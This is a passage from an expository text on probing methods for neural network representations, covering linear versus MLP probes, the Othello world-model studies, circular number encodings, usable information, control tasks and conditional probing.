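The theorem requires that each class have a nonzero probability, that the vectors have a finite mean, and that the loss be convex in the probe's outputs (the weighted sums before the softmax). A loss is convex if its value at the average of several outputs is never higher than the average of its values at those outputs. Cross-entropy and squared error are convex.

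Let ℓ(z, t) be the loss for output z when the correct label is t, and let m_t be the mean vector of class t. A linear probe outputs Wr + b for a representation r. Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity to any distribution, gives

E[ℓ(Wr + b, t) | t] ≥ ℓ(W m_t + b, t).

The left side is the probe's average loss on class t, and the right side is its loss on that class's mean vector. If every class has the same mean m, the right side is the loss of a probe that ignores the vectors and always outputs Wm + b. Therefore, no linear probe can beat the best constant guess.

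The converse follows from the gradient. Take a two-way label with classes 0 and 1, and let p be the share of cases in class 1. At the constant guess p, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the probe's weights is

p(1 − p)(m₀ − m₁).

If the class means m₀ and m₁ differ, moving the weights slightly towards m₁ − m₀ lowers the loss, but the improvement may be tiny. For example, if the means of two equally common classes differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in one direction and not at all in others, the best linear probe removes about 0.002 bits of uncertainty. That is less than the sampling error on a test set of 1,000 examples, so the experimenter would see the same null result as if the means were equal.

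Belrose and colleagues prove that a linear probe trained with squared error to predict a numerical property can do no better than a constant guess exactly when no entry of the vector covaries with the property. They developed the theorem to erase properties from vectors, but it applies to any linear probe.

### Two properties that logistic regression misses

Suppose a vector has two entries, x₁ and x₂. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the label is their product. The label is +1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so both classes have a mean of (0, 0). Logistic regression, a linear probe trained with cross-entropy, learns zero weights and gives every case a probability of 50%. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as if the vectors contained no information about the label, even though they determine it completely.

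An MLP probe needs only two hidden ReLU units to compute the label:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − 1 = |x₁ + x₂| − 1 = x₁x₂.

If the two entries agree, their sum is 2 or −2 and the formula gives 1. If they disagree, the sum is 0 and the formula gives −1.

The linear probe does no better than chance only because the entries are balanced. If x₁ were +1 in 60% of cases, the label would equal x₂ in those cases, and a probe that predicted x₂ would be right 60% of the time. In practice, a linear probe for this kind of property may therefore score slightly above chance, which could look like weak evidence of the property.

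The second example needs only one entry. In class A, it is −3 with probability 1/4 and +1 with probability 3/4. In class B, it is +3 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. Both means are zero, so logistic regression again returns a constant if the classes are equally common. Yet a probe that predicts A for positive values and B for negative ones is right 75% of the time.

This rule is also linear, so the failure comes from the loss used in training. With a weight of 0.5 on the entry, the probe assigns the correct label for class A a probability of 62% when the entry is +1 and 18% when it is −3. The losses are 0.68 and 2.45 bits, and their weighted average is 1.13 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit from guessing. Cross-entropy penalises the rare mistakes heavily because they lie far from the boundary. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, which makes it non-convex, and the theorem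 does not cover it.

When logistic regression finds nothing, a linear boundary may still beat chance. In the product example, such a boundary can classify three of the four points correctly. That 75% is consistent with statistical parity, a condition that Belrose and colleagues list as equivalent to equal class means. Statistical parity only requires every linear probe to have the same average output in each class, and a threshold on the output can beat chance even when those averages are equal.

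Vectors in real networks have hundreds of entries, so two class means are very unlikely to match in all of them by chance. A match is more likely when the property is built from other properties that the network represents, as in the best-known case of a misleading linear probe.

### Black and white, mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT-style transformer on lists of moves from such games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and its input included no description of the rules, the board or the colours.

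After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games could not explain this. Li and colleagues removed every game that opened on square C5, about a quarter of the possible games, and trained a new model on the rest. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty, using the 512-entry vector at the latest move. The linear probes reached 79.6% accuracy in the best layer and the MLP probes 98.3%. On a randomly initialised copy of the network, the accuracies were 73.3% and 74.6%, so the MLP probes were not simply computing the board from the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form.

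A probe could get close to 79.6% accuracy without distinguishing black from white. Four discs are on the board at the start and each move adds one, so about 47% of squares are empty on average over a game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on 47% of squares plus half of the remaining 53%, or 73.5%. The linear probe scored about the same on the random network. As Li and colleagues point out, whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves.

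Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but relabeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe for mine, yours or empty reached 90.9% accuracy after the first layer and 99.6% in the best layer. Their linear probe for black, white or empty never exceeded 75.0%.

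The two sets of labels differ by a multiplication. For a given square, let

- a = +1 if the disc is black, −1 if it is white and 0 if the square is empty;
- m = +1 if the disc is mine, −1 if it is yours and 0 if the square is empty;
- s = +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's.

On black's turn, "my" discs are the black ones, and on white's turn they are the white ones. For any occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 otherwise, let s be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's, and let the absolute colour a be +1 for black and −1 for white. Then a = s × m, as in the earlier example. Suppose the vector has one direction for m and another for s. If discs of each colour are equally common on black's and white's turns, black and white discs have the same average vector, and a linear probe cannot tell them apart.

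The balance isn't exact in a real game. Each move adds a disc of the mover's colour and flips at least one of the opponent's, so the player who has just moved tends to have more discs on the board. This imbalance lets a linear probe score slightly higher using s alone, which may partly explain why the scores exceed 73.5%.

The formula with two hidden units also works here, since |m + s| − 1 = a, including for empty squares, where m = 0 and |s| − 1 = 0. This is one way an MLP probe could succeed on black and white from a representation that is linear in mine and yours. If the representation has this form, two separate linear probes would also succeed, one for positions where black moves next and one for positions where white does, because s is constant within each set, so a equals m throughout one set and −m throughout the other.

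Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. They added the "mine" direction to the vectors to change a disc from yours to mine, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when the vectors were left alone. Li and colleagues had already changed the predictions by adjusting the vectors until the MLP probe decoded a different board, which left an average of 0.12 errors. The model therefore contained and used information that the linear probes for black and white had missed, and a simple vector addition was enough to change it.

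| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Garg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 79.6% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Black, white, empty | MLP | 98.3% | 98.7% | 89.2% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | not tested | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Mine, yours, empty | MLP | not tested | not tested | 98.5% |

The last column comes from a re-analysis by Garg, who compared each score with a floor. His strongest floor used a decoder that received, for each square, whether anyone had played there, which player it was and how long ago. This information describes the board as if no disc ever changed colour. The decoder scored 80% on black and white and 81% on mine and yours. The highest possible score is 100%, because the moves determine the board.

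By this standard, the linear probe for black and white scores below the floor and gives no evidence that the model tracks flipped discs. The MLP probe closes 45% of the gap between floor and ceiling. The linear probe for mine and yours closes 92%, which is strong evidence that the model does track flips. If we had only the first probe's score of 74.5%, we might have concluded that the model remembers only where discs were placed.

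How successful the linear probe looks also depends on the baseline. Garg's weakest baseline, which used only the move number and the square's position, reached 62% accuracy. The probe recovers 33% of the headroom above that baseline, which could be seen as a partial success. His MLP score is also lower than the earlier ones, probably because he trained on only about 4,700 positions per square. He treats his probe accuracies as lower bounds for this reason.

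In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tried to avoid choosing labels. They trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and learned linear maps that align one model's final-layer vectors with another's. The aligned vectors were very similar, which Yuan and Søgaard consider more direct evidence of a learned board than probes provide. But similarity alone doesn't show which properties the models have in common. All seven read the same kind of move lists, so their vectors might match because they encode the same moves.

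### Digits on a circle

Researchers have disagreed in a similar way about how language models represent numbers. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) trained probes to recover a number from a model's vectors. For numerical stability, the probes predicted log₂ of the number. An error of 0.1 on that scale is about 7% of the number, or about 36 if the number is 500. A probe could therefore track the size of numbers well and still rarely identify one exactly.

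*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) applied a stricter test to the embeddings of number tokens, counting a regression probe as correct only if its output rounded to the right integer. A sinusoidal probe, which matches the embedding against a table of wave-like codes with one row per integer, consistently did better and recovered the integers with very high accuracy for nearly all models. The probes scored zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, so they had not simply memorised the answers. The paper presents these results as contradicting the earlier finding of a linear encoding.

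We can see how a code based on waves would defeat a regression probe by placing the ten digits evenly around a circle. Suppose the vector for digit d contains cos(36°·d) and sin(36°·d). The digit is easy to read from the angle. But the best linear regression, if all digits are equally common, predicts

4.5 − cos(36°·d) − 3.08 sin(36°·d).

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
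| Prediction | 3.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.5 |

The regression can't distinguish 1 from 3 or 0 from 4, and rounding its output gives at most one correct digit. Researchers would call it a moderate success if they reported only its R² of 0.63, and a failure if they reported only exact matches.

A linear probe for whether the digit is even would do worse still. The even digits and the odd digits are each equally spaced around the circle, so both sets average to the centre. By the equal-means theorem, logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess, even though the vector determines the digit.

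But a linear classifier with ten outputs would succeed. It can give each digit k the score cos(36°·d − 36°·k), which is a weighted sum of the vector's two entries and is highest when k = d. So a linear probe's success on these vectors depends on whether the experimenter asks for a single number, a yes-or-no answer or one of ten labels.

A circular probe assumes that the digits lie on a circle. It learns two weighted sums that place each vector at a point in a plane, then reads the digit from the point's angle. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) trained one such probe for each digit of a number. In the best layer of Mistral 7B, the probes reconstructed every number in the validation set. In Llama 3 8B, probes trained only on numerals were also tested on the words "zero" to "fifty", and their accuracy peaked at 68.6% in layer 14. This suggests that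 the circles are not specific to digit tokens.

Circular and sinusoidal probes have done well in other settings too. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) gave a model arithmetic problems with three-digit numbers and tried to recover its answer from each layer. Linear probes performed poorly, but other probes recovered the answer with high accuracy in the deeper layers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) tested sinusoidal probes on the layers of six language models and found accuracies above 80% in all but two cases.

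These results don't rule out a linear component. A vector could contain both a rough linear code for a number's size and circular codes for its digits. The log-scale probes would then have detected the linear code, and the circular probes the circular ones.

Circular probes can also fail. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a circular probe for the last digit reached 84% test accuracy on the number embeddings of a transformer trained to add nine-digit numbers. On the embeddings of a transformer trained to add three-digit numbers, it reached 11%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The second model's embeddings showed no circular arrangement.

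Those embeddings still contain the last digit, because each number from 0 to 999 is a single token, and its embedding identifies it unless two tokens share the same one. The probe had to predict the last digit for numbers outside its training set, which is possible only if the embeddings follow a pattern that the probe can extend. Its failure shows that this model did not arrange its numbers in a circle by last digit. The embeddings could still follow a different pattern, but finding it would take a different probe.

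### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers often justify linear probes with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in vector space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* credits this wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. It counts 447 papers that used the term in 2025, up from 11 in 2023. The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all their features this way, from a weak version, in which they represent only some this way.

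Under the strong version, every feature that a network uses has its own direction, so if a well-trained linear probe found no direction for a property, we could infer that the network had no such feature at that layer. The weak version does not support this inference, because the property may be one of the exceptions.

The survey collects several counterexamples to the strong version. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that a recurrent network can store a token's position in concentric layers. If the vectors in each layer point evenly in all directions, every position has the same mean vector, and a linear probe learns nothing about position. Engels and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Also in 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three language models represent the numbers in two-digit addition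 as a spiral.

How far the circles contradict the hypothesis depends on how it is stated. They contradict the idea that each feature has a single direction along which its value rises and falls. But a linear classifier with seven outputs can read the day of the week from a circle, just as one with ten outputs can read a digit. The survey proposes a more precise definition, under which a feature is linearly represented at a given place in a model, over a given set of inputs, if some linear function of the vectors predicts it with an average loss below a stated tolerance. By that definition, the day of the week on a circle is linearly represented when we treat it as one of seven labels, but it may not be when we treat it as a number from 1 to 7.

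The definition also requires only that a good linear function exist, and training may not find it. If we measure loss by the share of wrong answers and allow 25%, the mirror-image classes described earlier are linearly represented, but logistic regression would still return a constant function.

There is also a good deal of evidence for linear representations. The survey cites 2025 work that found directions for political perspective, truthfulness, sycophancy and hallucination in language models, usually most clearly in the middle layers. Garg's MLP probe for "mine" and "yours" in Othello found nothing that his linear probe had missed, which is also consistent with linear representation.

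Experiments that change the vectors provide more direct support. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a direction that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The direction is active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for images of it. When the team held its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model's answer to a question about its physical form was that it was the bridge. The direction clearly affects the model's output, but ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the direction's everyday role.

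We should also expect the literature to overrepresent linear representations. Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks vectors into sums of directions, so it can only find directions. The survey notes that a substantial fraction of the papers it reviews assume the hypothesis to justify such tools, and that researchers can't rule out that nonlinear tools would work better unless they try them.

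It is still unclear why some features are linear and others are not. Existing theory mostly concerns the last layer, where the training objective favours a linear structure, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear representations in earlier layers. A partial explanation is how often related terms appear together in the training data. In 2025, Merullo and colleagues studied linear maps from the vector for one term to the vector for a related one in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. The maps worked for relations whose terms often appear together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their CEOs. Hernandez and colleagues had noticed the same contrast a year earlier in a model that had learned both relations well, so it could name CEOs that no linear map could find.

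## Probe size and ease of extraction

Researchers can try a larger probe when a linear one fails, but a large enough probe can succeed on almost anything. It could recover the sentence from the vector and tag the parts of speech itself, so its success might show only that the network preserved its input. A small probe lacks the capacity to do this. If it succeeds, the network has probably already mostly separated nouns from verbs, so researchers take its success as a sign that the information is easy to access.

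Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* illustrates the difference with imaginary boxes that receive logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a formula with many true-or-false variables, and solving it means finding values that make the formula true. Nobody knows a fast method that works for all such puzzles. One box solves the puzzle but writes the answer in code, with "blep" for true and "fren" for false, or the reverse. Another box prints a serial number unique to the puzzle. Both outputs determine the answer in principle, because the serial number identifies the formula. But reading the coded answer takes only a two-word dictionary, while anyone given the serial number still has to solve the puzzle. An untrained network is closer to the box that prints serial numbers.

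### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this idea into a quantity. Choose a family V of decoders, such as all linear probes on vectors of 768 entries. Let H_V(T | R) be the lowest average loss that any decoder in V can reach when it predicts the tag T from the representation R, and let H_V(T) be the lowest loss without the representation. The usable information, also called V-information, is the difference:

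I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

The definition requires that decoders in V be able to ignore the vector, so usable information is never negative. A linear probe can ignore the vector by setting its weights to zero. Linear and MLP probes can also output any fixed set of probabilities, so for them H_V(T) is the ordinary entropy H(T). If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information.

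In the earlier example, where the label is the product of two entries that are each +1 or −1, the same vectors carry 0 bits of usable information for linear probes and 1 bit for MLP probes with two hidden units. The choice of probe family can therefore decide whether a probe succeeds. Hewitt describes the family as a hypothesis about the form of the mapping from the representation to the property, and a failed probe is evidence against that hypothesis.

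Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to show how much usable information can differ from mutual information. Suppose an army encrypts its orders with the RSA cipher, and half of the orders are to attack and half to retreat. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt every message, so the encrypted text has 1 bit of mutual information with the order. But for any practical text classifier, the usable information is close to zero. Decrypting the message raises the usable information to nearly 1 bit.

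By the data-processing inequality, computation can never increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information, and a network's layers can do this too. In the product example, suppose a layer computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂). A linear probe fails completely on the layer's input but succeeds completely on its output, even though the layer loses information by giving the same output for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The output keeps 1.5 of the input's 2 bits, including the whole bit about the label, which a linear probe can now use.

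A linear probe may succeed on one model and fail on another even if both contain the same information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that two representations can appear different when measured with a limited decoder and identical when measured with a more expressive one.

### What a failure settles

With these definitions, we can divide the mutual information between a representation and a tag into three parts:

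| Part of the mutual information | Size |
|---|---|
| Extracted by this probe | H(T) − loss |
| Missed because of imperfect training | loss − H_V(T \| R) |
| Out of reach of the whole family | I(T;R) − I_V(R → T) |

A failed probe extracts close to zero information. If we can also show that better training would have extracted little more, then the information usable by the probe family V is close to zero. The failure still puts no upper bound on the information that V can't extract, because that depends on decoders nobody has tried.

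It is possible to limit the effect of the training sample. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of usable information from N examples is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, within

4·ℜ_N + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

of the true value. Here ℜ_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random noise on N examples, and B is a limit on the size of the log-probabilities. Suppose the probe never assigns a probability below about 0.7%, so that B = 5. With 10,000 examples, the term with B alone is 0.39 bits at 95% confidence, and with a million examples it is 0.04 bits. The theorem covers the worst case, so errors in practice are usually much smaller. It also assumes that training finds the best decoder for the sample, which is realistic for a linear probe, whose loss is convex, but not guaranteed for an MLP.

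Null results from small probes can be more conclusive, but they cover a narrower family of probes. We would learn more about the representation if every large MLP failed, but that is much harder to establish.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how well different probes can learn arbitrary labels. They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept in every sentence, so "love" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

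Testing on held-out sentences does not prevent memorisation, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The parameter counts below assume that ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries.

| Probe | Parameters | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, rank 10 | 10,735 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
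| Linear | 46,125 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 10,745 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 1,070,045 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe learned the real tags far better than the random ones. If it had only memorised individual words, its two scores would have been similar. The vectors must therefore group words by part of speech in a way that a linear probe can use. This doesn't show that the vectors encode a word's role in its particular sentence, because grouping words by their usual part of speech would also produce a large gap.

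The MLP with 1,000 hidden units could memorise a random tag for nearly every word, so it might have scored almost as well on vectors with no such grouping. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about how ELMo arranges its vectors, but it isn't evidence that the grouping is absent, since the linear probe found it in the same vectors. Barez and colleagues likewise say that low selectivity leaves open whether the probe relied on the structure of interest.

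With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the MLP lost 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 on the random ones. The other 990 units had therefore added almost nothing except memorisation. The smaller MLP's success is better evidence than the larger one's that the real tags are easy to extract, but weaker evidence than the linear probe's.

A control task is also useful when a probe fails. If a probe learns random tags well but the real property badly, its training works and it can extract some information from the vectors. The property must be harder for it to extract than the word's identity. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports such a case for a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree and its distance from the word it depends on. In both models studied, selectivity for these properties rose steadily but stayed negative throughout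 training. The paper explains that both properties depend more on context than on the word itself, so a control label fixed for each word is easier to learn. Negative selectivity here doesn't mean that the models had no information about grammar.

Selectivity also depends on how the experimenter divides the data. For properties of short word sequences, the same paper put different sequences in the training and test sets, so memorisation didn't help. The control probes did worse than a constant guess (a negative R²), which made selectivity higher than the real probe's score.

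### What the control score depends on

Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to interpret a comparison that would otherwise look like a failed probe. The 1,000-unit MLP predicted the real tags with 97.0% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 97.1% from a baseline that passed ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained recurrent network. From accuracy alone, one might conclude that the second layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

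The control scores were further apart, at 88.2% on the second layer and 95.5% on the untrained baseline. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe could easily identify words from the baseline vectors and look up their usual tags, but had to rely more on learned structure in the second layer. Pimentel and colleagues interpret the same result as a reason to use a better probe. They think the linear probe's slightly higher score on the second layer (96.6%, against 96.3% on the baseline) shows at most that the information is easier to extract there.

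These scores came from the same kind of probe, so the control score must depend partly on the vectors. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raised this objection explicitly in *Probing via Prompting*. They froze GPT-2 and, instead of attaching a classifier, trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that prompted the model to output the tag. They compared this method with an MLP and a linear probe on both trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

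| Method | Trained: real tags | Trained: control tags | Random: real tags | Random: control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| MLP probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 47.89% | 45.71% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 38.84% | 35.76% |

Prompting learned almost nothing from the random network, where always guessing the most common tag would score 12.58%. By that test, it was the method least able to learn the task on its own. But it was also the least selective method, because it had the highest control score on the trained network, 74.48%. That score dropped to 7.66% when the network's weights were random, so the control score does not measure only a method's own capacity.

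Because of this objection, we can't treat control accuracy as a measure of the probe alone. Selectivity still shows whether a given method learns the real labels more easily than arbitrary ones on a given set of vectors. The gap between the MLP and linear probes on the real tags doesn't isolate the effect of probe size, because the linear probe read only the last layer, while the MLP read a learned mixture of all the layers.

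### The case for the best-performing probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject limiting a probe's size. Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so the best-performing one gives the tightest bound. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn to predict tags from vectors only if the vectors contain information about the tags.

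The Turkish comparison of BERT with fastText comes from their test of this approach in eleven languages. For each language and type of vector, they trained 50 MLPs of different sizes and settings and chose the one with the lowest validation loss. The table gives the remaining uncertainty about the tag on the test set, in bits. They calculated the gains before rounding.

| Language | Training words | BERT | fastText | Gain from BERT |
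|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
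| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

The BERT probes removed at least 76% of the part-of-speech tag's entropy in every language, but they beat fastText in only five. The largest gain, in Korean, was under 9% of the entropy. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most words have a fairly predictable part of speech, so tagging reveals little about how a model represents context. When they probed for the grammatical relation between two words instead, BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages, but its largest gain was only 12% of the entropy.

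The negative gains show how hard the approach is to put into practice. A perfect probe on BERT can't do worse than one on fastText, so the best of 50 MLPs must have fallen short of perfect in at least six languages, including Finnish, where it had over 160,000 training words. The experiment came closer to measuring usable information, for this family of MLPs and this amount of data.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to the design of control tasks. A control task gives each word only one tag, so it removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging depend on context. Its ideal solution is a look-up table that returns the memorised tag for each known word and the most common tag for the rest. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. This is a fair point about language, but a probe that memorises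 tags learns them from the experimenter's labels, so its success is weak evidence that the network had learned them.

The two sides also disagree about which mistakes matter. Hewitt and Liang found that the MLP often mislabelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspect that it combined separate cues for plurals and names, and so made a distinction that was absent from the representation itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP was more accurate overall, so it was less likely to mislead.

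Much of the dispute arises because one side measures whether information is present and the other measures whether it is accessible. Testing for presence requires the best available probe, and once a larger probe has succeeded, a smaller one's failure is not evidence of absence. Accessibility has to be defined for a specific decoder, so the smaller probe's failure is part of the answer. The choice of control matters less. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that with cross-entropy instead of accuracy, selectivity and the gain over a baseline representation have closely related estimation errors. Under idealised assumptions about the randomisation, the two are equivalent.

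### Accuracy against complexity

Researchers can report results for many probe sizes instead of choosing one. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) plots each probe's accuracy against its complexity and keeps those that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The resulting curve shows how much accuracy improves with each increase in complexity.

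One study trained 100 linear probes for each combination of language, task and type of vector, limiting the rank of the weight matrix in half of them and penalizing its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, in the other half. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, part-of-speech probes were more accurate with either fastText or "one-hot" vectors, which carry only the identity of the word, than with BERT at every level of the norm. In English, one-hot vectors did best with simple probes, and ALBERT, a relative of BERT, did best with complex ones. If we judged representations only by what the simplest probes can extract, we would conclude that one-hot vectors encode more grammar than BERT does.

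The comparison favours the one-hot vectors somewhat, because they were trainable while the other vectors stayed fixed. Training could store information about each word in the one-hot vectors, where the norm of the probe's matrix doesn't count it. But knowing which word it is also helps with the task, since a simple dictionary look-up gets 86% of English tags right.

In a second set of experiments, *Pareto Probing* used MLPs with up to five hidden layers and measured each probe's complexity by how well it could memorise shuffled labels. On part-of-speech tagging, the simple probes were as accurate as the complex ones. The differences were clearer on dependency parsing, which requires finding the grammatical structure of a whole sentence. There, the area under the English curve was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. Marathi was an exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText.

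All these comparisons depend on how one measures complexity. The ELMo probes show that the number of parameters can be a poor measure. The 10-unit MLP has less than a quarter as many parameters as the full linear probe, but it scored 9.4 points higher on the control task.

A linear probe's rank limits how many independent weighted sums of the vector it can use. The rank-10 linear probe and the 10-unit MLP both reduce the vector to ten sums, and they have almost the same number of parameters. But the MLP scored 80.6% on the control task and the linear probe scored 64.0%, because the MLP also applies a ReLU to each sum.

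A linear probe's norm measures the size of its weights. Multiplying all the weights by 100 makes the norm 100 times larger but doesn't change the probe's rank or number of parameters. A penalty on the norm discourages the large weights that a probe needs to separate close vectors, whereas a limit on the rank rules out some functions.

Depth alone isn't a reliable measure of a probe's capacity. An MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of vectors if it has enough hidden units, so a wide, shallow probe may have more capacity than a narrow, deep one.

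Methods meant to restrict a probe can fail to do so. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular method when Hewitt and Liang ran their experiments. A dropout rate of 0.4 slightly increased their 1,000-unit MLP's accuracy on the random tags, from 92.8% to 93.4%. Anyone reporting that "a simple probe failed" should therefore explain in what sense the probe was simple.

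### Conditional probing

A probe may also fail to beat a baseline because the representation and the baseline contain different information. Hewitt imagines a representation that marks a word's part of speech only when it isn't the word's usual one, and is zero otherwise. In his example sentence, "record" appears once as a noun and once as a verb. A probe on fixed word embeddings gets 75% of the tags right, because it must give both occurrences the same tag. A probe on the imagined representation gets only 25%, even though the representation contains exactly the information that the embeddings lack.

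Conditional probing detects this by giving one probe the baseline B and another probe both the baseline and the representation R. In Hewitt's example, the combined probe gets every tag right, a gain of 25 points. If one measures performance by cross-entropy, the gain estimates the conditional usable information:

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | R, B).

With ideal training, the gain from adding a representation to a probe's baseline input can't be negative, because the probe can always ignore the representation. If Pimentel and colleagues had given their Turkish probe the fastText vectors as well as BERT's, any remaining negative gain would have been an obvious sign of imperfect training.

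A positive gain may depend on combining the two inputs. In the product example, suppose the baseline contains one entry and the representation contains the other. The representation alone has no information about the label, but an MLP that receives both can predict it perfectly.

Hewitt and his co-authors tested conditional probing with linear probes. Parts of speech are more accessible in ELMo's first layer than in its second, and Hewitt and Liang had suspected that this was because word identity is easier to read from the first. When the probes also received the input embeddings, the difference fell by about half, so word identity explains only part of it. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, the part-of-speech information that the embeddings lack remained accessible in much deeper layers than it had seemed to be under the usual comparison.

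### Reading small and large probes together

Neither a small nor a large probe is suited to every question, so it helps to train both and run a control for the large one.

| Small probe | Large probe | Large probe's control score | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Any | The information is present and accessible to the small family. |
| Fails | Succeeds | Much lower than its real score | The information is present and accessible to the large family. Its form may be one that the small family cannot read. |
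| Fails | Succeeds | About as high as its real score | The information is present, but the large probe may have memorised labels for each word. |
| Fails | Fails | Any | Neither probe could extract the information from these examples. It may still be present. |

The Othello experiments are an example of a large probe succeeding where a small one fails, while scoring low on the control. Only the MLP probes could reliably tell black discs from white ones, and on a randomised copy of the network they did little better than the linear probes. This control randomised the network instead of the labels but served the same purpose.

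The larger probe's advantage was harder to interpret when Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, reached 89.0%. A 1,000-unit MLP reached 92.3%, but it also scored 93.0% on the control task, so the extra 3.3 points might have come from memorisation. With stronger penalties on large weights, the MLP fell to 90.5% and the bilinear probe rose to 91.0%. An MLP with two hidden layers and a limited rank still reached 92.8%, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure. However, the limited-rank MLP also scored 89.8% on the control task, so the evidence for this conclusion is limited.

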